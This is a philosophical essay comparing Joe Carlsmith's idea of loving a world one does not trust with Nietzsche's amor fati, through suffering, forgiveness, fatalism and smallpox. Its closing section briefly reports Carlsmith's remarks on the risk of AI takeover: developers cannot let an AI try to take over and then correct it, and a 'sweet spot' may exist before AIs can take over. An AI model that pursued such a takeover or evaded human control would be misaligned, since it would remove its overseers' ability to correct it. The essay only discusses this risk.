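The simplest reason to love the world would be that it contains so much good. Carlsmith agrees that this is the most basic reason, but he does not rely on it, because he thinks we don't yet know how much good there is or how it compares with the pain. We have seen only a small part of the history of one planet.

Carlsmith has not claimed that the world is good overall, so he can escape an argument that troubles many other atheists. Nagasawa, in *Response to Graham Oppy's Review of The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, points out that evolution by natural selection inevitably causes suffering for countless animals. He thinks this should disturb "modest optimists", who expect our environment to be, overall and fundamentally, not bad. Aakko observes that the problem comes from their optimism rather than their atheism.

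Carlsmith also thinks that how good the world is depends partly on what people do. He calls reality as a whole "the Real", and sometimes "God", without implying that it is good or a person. People are part of reality, though deep atheists often talk as if they stood apart from it, judging it or fighting it. People have not yet made all their choices, and by choosing to be just and gentle they can create more justice and gentleness in the world, which Carlsmith calls "creating God".

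The reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to someone who chooses cruelty, since a torturer is also part of reality and makes it worse. No choice can bring Yehuda back. People may affect only a tiny part of the universe, and Carlsmith says only that "at least some small part" of God's nature is up to us.

Nielsen gives more credit to the universe itself. He calls himself an "optimistic cosmist" because the laws of physics show no sign of caring about us, yet they allow tiny creatures to understand their surroundings and make parts of them safe. We can easily imagine a universe where nobody could do this. But the same laws may also allow people to wreck the good world they build. Nielsen takes seriously Bostrom's suggestion that many civilizations may discover a technology that destroys them, and he says the prospect of superintelligent AI is testing his optimism.

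### Can anyone forgive a universe?

One reader of Carlsmith's series objected that trust and distrust are social emotions, so anyone who feels them towards nature is treating it as a person. On this view, a deep atheist has only replaced a loving God with a cold one, and a more thorough atheist would stop seeing a person there at all. Carlsmith's language is open to this objection, since he writes that the Real "calls" and refers to it as God.

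Many philosophers also reserve trust for people. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes Annette Baier's view that we can rely on objects but not trust them. Suppose a colleague walks past your door just before noon every day, and you take this as your signal to go and teach. You may be disappointed if they don't come one day, but you would feel betrayed if they had promised to knock and didn't. For Baier, the feeling of betrayal shows that you had trusted them.

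Nguyen replies that people also trust objects, in the sense that they stop asking whether an object will do its job. A climber can trust a rope, and most of us trust the ground until we cross a muddy field full of gopher holes and start testing every step. We distrust the field without suspecting it of bad intentions, and a deep atheist can distrust the universe in the same way. Carlsmith defines trustworthiness as a forecast, which also doesn't require a person.

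Nielsen raises a related doubt about calling the universe friendly or hostile, because these ideas come from the evolution of mammals and a few other animals and may be parochial. Carlsmith can avoid this problem by asking only whether things are likely to turn out well by our own standards.

Love can survive the objection too, because people love mountains, music and cities without believing they have minds. Mother love is a more awkward comparison, since a child needs its mother and can respond to her. But Carlsmith could say he means only the conduct of a committed person, who keeps paying attention, refuses to give up and tries to repair what is wrong. One can do this for a world that will never notice. He also opposes experience machines, imaginary devices that would give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and refusing to enter one could be a form of loyalty to reality.

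Forgiveness is harder to defend, because it normally requires someone who has done wrong. If the universe is innocent, as Carlsmith believes, there is nothing to forgive it for. In an earlier essay on "the innocent gene", he criticized people who blame genes as if they were moral agents. According to *the innocent self*, a blog post about that essay, he thought words like "selfish" encourage this mistake. Yet he ends his discussion of forgiveness by asking us to extend to God the grace we hope for ourselves.

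Carlsmith could reply that God, in his sense, includes guilty people, or that "forgiving" the universe just means letting go of a grievance against it. The first reply explains how one could forgive those people, but not how one could forgive the universe as a whole. The second describes something worth doing, but it isn't forgiveness. Ruth can forgive the friend but not the water, because when she stops blaming the water she is correcting a mistake.

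Another reader felt no loyalty to the universe when reading Chesterton, and worried that Carlsmith was applying emotions to situations they don't suit. People in Chinese history, for example, had likened the sovereign to a parent or a god, and so transferred to the sovereign feelings that belonged elsewhere. This is a better objection, because an emotion can be misplaced even if it can be felt toward things other than people.

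Carlsmith's partial answer is a love of the world that doesn't assume the world will protect us or that we must obey it. By contrast, a subject who loves the emperor as a father may expect protection and obey orders that he should refuse. Carlsmith's kind of love would still become dangerous if it led people to excuse the world's horrors or to expect fewer of them. Ruth can come to love the water again, as long as she still checks the weather before her daughter goes sailing.

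## Is Carlsmith's love of the world a form of amor fati?

Carlsmith and Nietzsche both deny that anyone arranged the world for our good, and both look for a way to love it anyway. Their views are similar enough to suggest that Nietzsche influenced Carlsmith, but Carlsmith has said very little about him.

### What Carlsmith says about Nietzsche

Carlsmith dedicated the series to Walter Kaufmann, a philosopher who taught at Princeton until his death in 1980. Schacht (2012) writes in *Translating Nietzsche* that no one has been more prominent in translating and interpreting Nietzsche in English. But Carlsmith gives no reason in the dedication, and Kaufmann also wrote widely on existentialism (Penguin Random House, *Walter Kaufmann*). The dedication suggests that Carlsmith knows Nietzsche's work, but it doesn't reveal his view of amor fati.

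Carlsmith came closer to the subject in his 2024 interview with Patel, in a chapter titled "Nietzsche, C.S. Lewis, and AI". Patel read out a passage that describes man as a rope stretched over an abyss between the animal and the superman. He wondered how earlier writers could have foreseen that people might shape something smarter than themselves. Carlsmith replied that he had "a much better grip" on Lewis than on Nietzsche there, and talked about Lewis instead.

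Carlsmith does not name Nietzsche in the closing essay, in *Problems of evil*, in his Stanford lecture, or in the main text of his essays on Lewis and on the economist Robin Hanson. We can compare Carlsmith's ideas with Nietzsche's, but we can't tell from these works whether Nietzsche influenced him.

### Must a lover of fate affirm pointless suffering?

Ruth can trace some of the good in her life to her brother's death, but much suffering leads to no such good. Mollison (2024), in *An unreserved yea-saying even to suffering*, takes two examples from the debate about whether God exists. In one, a fawn is trapped in a forest fire, lies badly burned for several days and then dies. In the other, a real case from Flint, Michigan, someone tortured and strangled a five-year-old child on New Year's Day 1986.

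Philosophers call suffering gratuitous if it contributes nothing to any valued end. Mollison builds an argument against Nietzsche from it:

1. Some extreme suffering is gratuitous.
2. If life were worth affirming, it would contain no such suffering.
3. So life is not worth affirming.

Mollison thinks it doesn't help enough to reply that Nietzsche affirms life as a whole and need not affirm the child's murder by itself. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche's ideal person shouts "da capo", the musical instruction to play a piece again from the beginning, and wants the whole performance repeated just as it was. Wanting this means wanting a whole that includes the murder.

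Nor can a defender of Nietzsche fall back on his idea of overcoming, because the fawn and the child overcame nothing.

Mollison's own defence is that we cannot know that the first premise is true. A novice playing chess against Bobby Fischer may see no point in one of Fischer's moves, but it would be rash to conclude that it had none. Nietzsche thought that we barely know our own drives, let alone another person's, so we are often wrong about what a misfortune did for someone. Mollison admits that this hardly applies to the child, so he turns to the claim that the murder added nothing to the value of life as a whole. Nietzsche says that to judge that, we would need to stand outside life and also know it as well as everyone who has ever lived.

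The philosopher Simon May objects to any defence of this sort. He argues that a person who takes comfort in the thought that suffering may have a hidden justification has already found life wanting, and that Nietzsche diagnosed the need for such a justification as a symptom of rejecting life. Mollison agrees with May about Nietzsche and strengthens the defence to answer the objection. On the stronger version, there is no hidden justification to hope for, because the idea of a standpoint outside life makes no sense. No argument can show whether life is worth affirming, so affirmation has to be a feeling about life.

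This does block the argument against Nietzsche, but it gives nobody a reason to affirm life. It also applies only to judgments about life as a whole, and we don't have to stand outside life to see that what happened in Flint was terrible for the child.

Carlsmith insists on that smaller judgement when he says that bad things are bad. He grants that badness "rarely comes pure", but he thinks a thing can still be bad overall. More experience might settle his doubts about how good the world is on balance, but on Mollison's reading of Nietzsche, no amount of experience could settle that question.

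### Did Nietzsche try to justify suffering?

Carlsmith wants to love the world without a theodicy. Scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche did too, and Janaway sets out their positions in *On the very idea of "justifying suffering"*. Raymond Geuss thinks Nietzsche's first book, *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), offered a kind of theodicy by declaring existence justified "only as an aesthetic phenomenon", and that Nietzsche later dropped the project. May thinks Nietzsche never entirely dropped it. On May's account, Nietzsche moved towards a joy in life that needs no justification, with amor fati as its ideal, but still hoped that higher goals would redeem suffering.

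Janaway doubts that the word "theodicy" helps. Nietzsche used it only three times in his published works, always before 1876. Janaway finds a more modest claim in the later books, that suffering is not bad in itself, because its value depends on what it becomes part of in a particular life. He cites Kay Redfield Jamison, who has bipolar disorder. When asked whether she would choose to have it again, she said that, strangely enough, she thought she would, because it had made her feel more things more deeply. But Janaway adds that suffering can ruin people, and that in Nietzsche's view nothing guarantees that it will have a meaning.

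If Janaway is right, Nietzsche and Carlsmith are closer than their slogans suggest. Both can say that Ruth gained something through her grief and that the child in Flint gained nothing. Janaway also points to a passage in *Human, All Too Human* that Carlsmith could fully accept. Nietzsche says there that people find patches of happiness amid misfortune, like little gardens on volcanic soil, but that it would be ludicrous to claim that this happiness justifies the suffering.

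But Nietzsche wrote that passage before he had the idea of amor fati, which requires more. A person who wants nothing to be different has to want even the murder back. Janaway's account explains how Jamison could want her illness back, but not how anyone could want the murder back. May's ungrounded joy would not need an explanation, but Janaway points out that Nietzsche says little to describe it, and May admits that we must describe it for him. Carlsmith's view is easier to hold on this point, since he never has to want the murder.

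### Is mother love the same as agape?

Han-Pile's reading of amor fati as agape, a love that does not depend on merit, sounds much like the mother love that Carlsmith takes from Fromm. In both, a person goes on loving something after seeing its faults, without having to calculate that the good outweighs the bad. Carlsmith says explicitly that he doesn't want to reduce spirituality to that kind of calculation.

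Amor fati and mother love involve different attitudes to faults. Someone who loves fate in Han-Pile's sense comes to value even what repelled them. The mother in Carlsmith's account pays her son's rent, hides the bank card and hopes he will stop gambling, but she doesn't come to value the gambling. If she wanted nothing about him to be different, we would start to wonder whether she loved him. Mother love therefore includes a wish for change, which someone who loves fate is supposed to give up.

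Agape and Carlsmith's love also differ in how far a person can choose them. Nobody can produce agape at will, but a mother can keep up a commitment on days when she feels no warmth. Carlsmith's love is a commitment of this kind, which makes it less exalted than agape but more dependable.

Carlsmith's love of the world also has a limit, since he would destroy hell if it existed. Nietzsche sets no such limit, and it is hard to see how he could, because a person who affirmed the world only if it met some standard would be judging it by its merits.

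Carlsmith does leave room for something more like Nietzsche's yes. He mentions a possible "more wholehearted" affirmation, in which father and mother would speak in unison. This could happen if reality turned out to be good enough to satisfy the father as well, since both parents want joy for their children. But this yes has to wait for evidence, and partly for what people do, whereas Nietzsche's listener must answer the demon on the night it appears.

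The passage where Nietzsche comes closest to Carlsmith is not about amor fati. In the preface he added to *The Gay Science* after a long illness, Nietzsche writes that trust in life has gone and that life itself has become a problem. He adds, in lines Mollison quotes, that "Even love of life is still possible", but that one loves differently, as one loves a person "who gives us doubts". This is almost the title of Carlsmith's closing essay, "Loving a world you don't trust". This kind of love does not require wanting everything to happen again.

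### Why change anything if you love fate?

In *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche wants nothing to be different, either "forward" or backward. On a quick reading, this seems to forbid all planning, because if whatever is coming deserves our love, there is no point in trying to make an AI safe or mending a leaky boat.

Nietzsche dealt with this worry in *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880), section 61. He argued that each person is a piece of fate, so whether someone struggles against what is coming or gives up, their response is part of how it comes about. He thought people fear fatalism because they picture fate as separate from them and certain to win. He returned to the idea that a person is a piece of fate in *Twilight of the Idols*, where he adds that "there is nothing outside the whole".

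So fatalism does not entail idleness. Suppose it is already settled that Ruth's daughter will come home safely from sailing. It may be settled because Ruth will check the weather and the instructor will patch the hull. If they stayed in bed because they thought the outcome was fixed, they would remove some of the causes of her safe return. Cicero's patient makes the same mistake when he refuses to call a doctor.

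Carlsmith reaches nearly the same position without Nietzsche. He answers Lewis by counting human choices as part of nature. He adds that choosing not to choose would also be part of nature, so stepping aside does not leave the future to something purer than human decisions.

But knowing that my choice is part of fate doesn't tell me what to choose. The instructor who patches the hull and the one who lets it leak are equally part of fate. Carlsmith relies on ordinary values to choose, such as the justice and gentleness he has in mind when he talks of "creating God". Nietzsche has goals too, such as creating and overcoming, but he can't get them from amor fati, because a person who would love either outcome equally needs some other reason to work for one of them.

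The obvious way to reconcile amor fati with trying to shape the future is to apply them at different times. Before an event, a lover of fate doesn't know what is fated, so they act on whatever they care about. Afterwards, they love what happened. This makes amor fati livable, but it weakens Nietzsche's requirement that one want nothing to be different "forward", because such a person does want one future rather than another while the outcome is open.

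Letting the second attitude influence the first is also dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values will keep drifting even without AI, until our descendants' values would horrify us. He asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't get to determine ours. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we carelessly filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered, but that would not show that we had done well.

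He gave Patel a similar warning. People may be happy that evolution produced creatures who care about music and love as well as survival, but they should not infer that they will be just as happy when an AI they created departs from what they intended.

Much the same is true of eternal recurrence. Ruth may be able to look back and want her life again, including the drowning, because it led to her daughter. But wanting it again doesn't help her decide whether to let another child go out in a bad boat. If anyone survives, someone will probably be able to affirm whatever results.

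### Smallpox

Smallpox, one of Carlsmith's examples of an enemy worth fighting, killed people for many centuries before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. It is a good test of whether his love of the world is a form of amor fati because it involves past suffering, a successful human effort and a danger that could return.

On the weak reading of amor fati, a lover of fate affirms a history that includes the past deaths. On the strong reading, they must also love the epidemics as necessary parts of that history. Eternal recurrence makes this demand vivid, because the same children would catch the disease again in every round. Carlsmith can say that the virus was innocent and the deaths were simply bad, and he can love the world in which they happened while wishing they hadn't.

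The eradication is easier for both Nietzsche and Carlsmith to love. The vaccinators were pieces of fate, and Nietzsche could admire them for overcoming something difficult. But the strong reading of amor fati has the odd result that we should love the disease and its destruction for the same reason, because both were necessary, whereas Carlsmith can celebrate the destruction because he hated the disease.

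A scene Carlsmith singles out in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel shows the contrast with Nietzsche. Harry faces a dementor, a hooded creature that turns out to be a shadow of death. Other wizards drive dementors off by filling their minds with happy thoughts, but Harry looks straight at this one, thinks of people one day putting an end to death, and destroys it. Nietzsche's New Year's resolution was to look away rather than wage war, and Harry does the reverse. Carlsmith doesn't endorse everything about Harry, and he hears too much contempt when Harry calls dementors "little nuisances", but he included the scene as a corrective to his praise of yin.

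Suppose a laboratory still holds a sample of the virus in a freezer with a faulty lock. Amor fati doesn't forbid replacing the lock, so a follower of Nietzsche and a follower of Carlsmith might both do it. If they are too late and the virus escapes, both can treat the sick and fit a better lock. But Nietzsche's follower must also try to want the outbreak to have happened as it did, while Carlsmith's can call it a disaster and regret it.

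A defender of Nietzsche could say that regret adds nothing useful, since a person can learn from a mistake without wishing it undone. That is sometimes true, and regret can turn into the revenge on the past that Zarathustra describes. But people who expect to love any outcome may not try as hard to prevent bad ones. Carlsmith associates real caring with black, the colour of power in his scheme. He compares it to the discipline of soldiers whose friends will die if they are wrong, and says it does not blur the difference between success and failure. Amor fati doesn't have to blur that difference beforehand, but it requires us to stop minding it afterwards.

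### Loving fate when the stakes are final

People can come to love an outcome after it happens only if they survive it, and with AI they may not. Carlsmith explained to Patel that developers can't give an AI a real chance to take over, watch it kill everyone and then correct it. They have to judge from safer tests how it would behave in a situation it has never faced.

Carlsmith did not conclude that people should seize all the control they can. He hoped that developers could use a "sweet spot", a period when AIs are capable enough to help with safety research and security but not yet able to take over. He thought this might work with enough resources, but that companies under pressure from rivals might spend their computing power on building the next model instead.

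When Patel asked what might make people look back in a hundred years and regret their efforts at alignment, Carlsmith described two possibilities. Basic precautions might turn out to have been enough, and people would wish they had cured cancer sooner. Or the AIs might turn out to have mattered morally, and people would be horrified at having deleted them, experimented on them and altered their minds at will. Under Nietzsche's ideal, our descendants would want even these mistakes to happen again. Carlsmith raises these regrets now, while people can still avoid the mistakes that would cause them.
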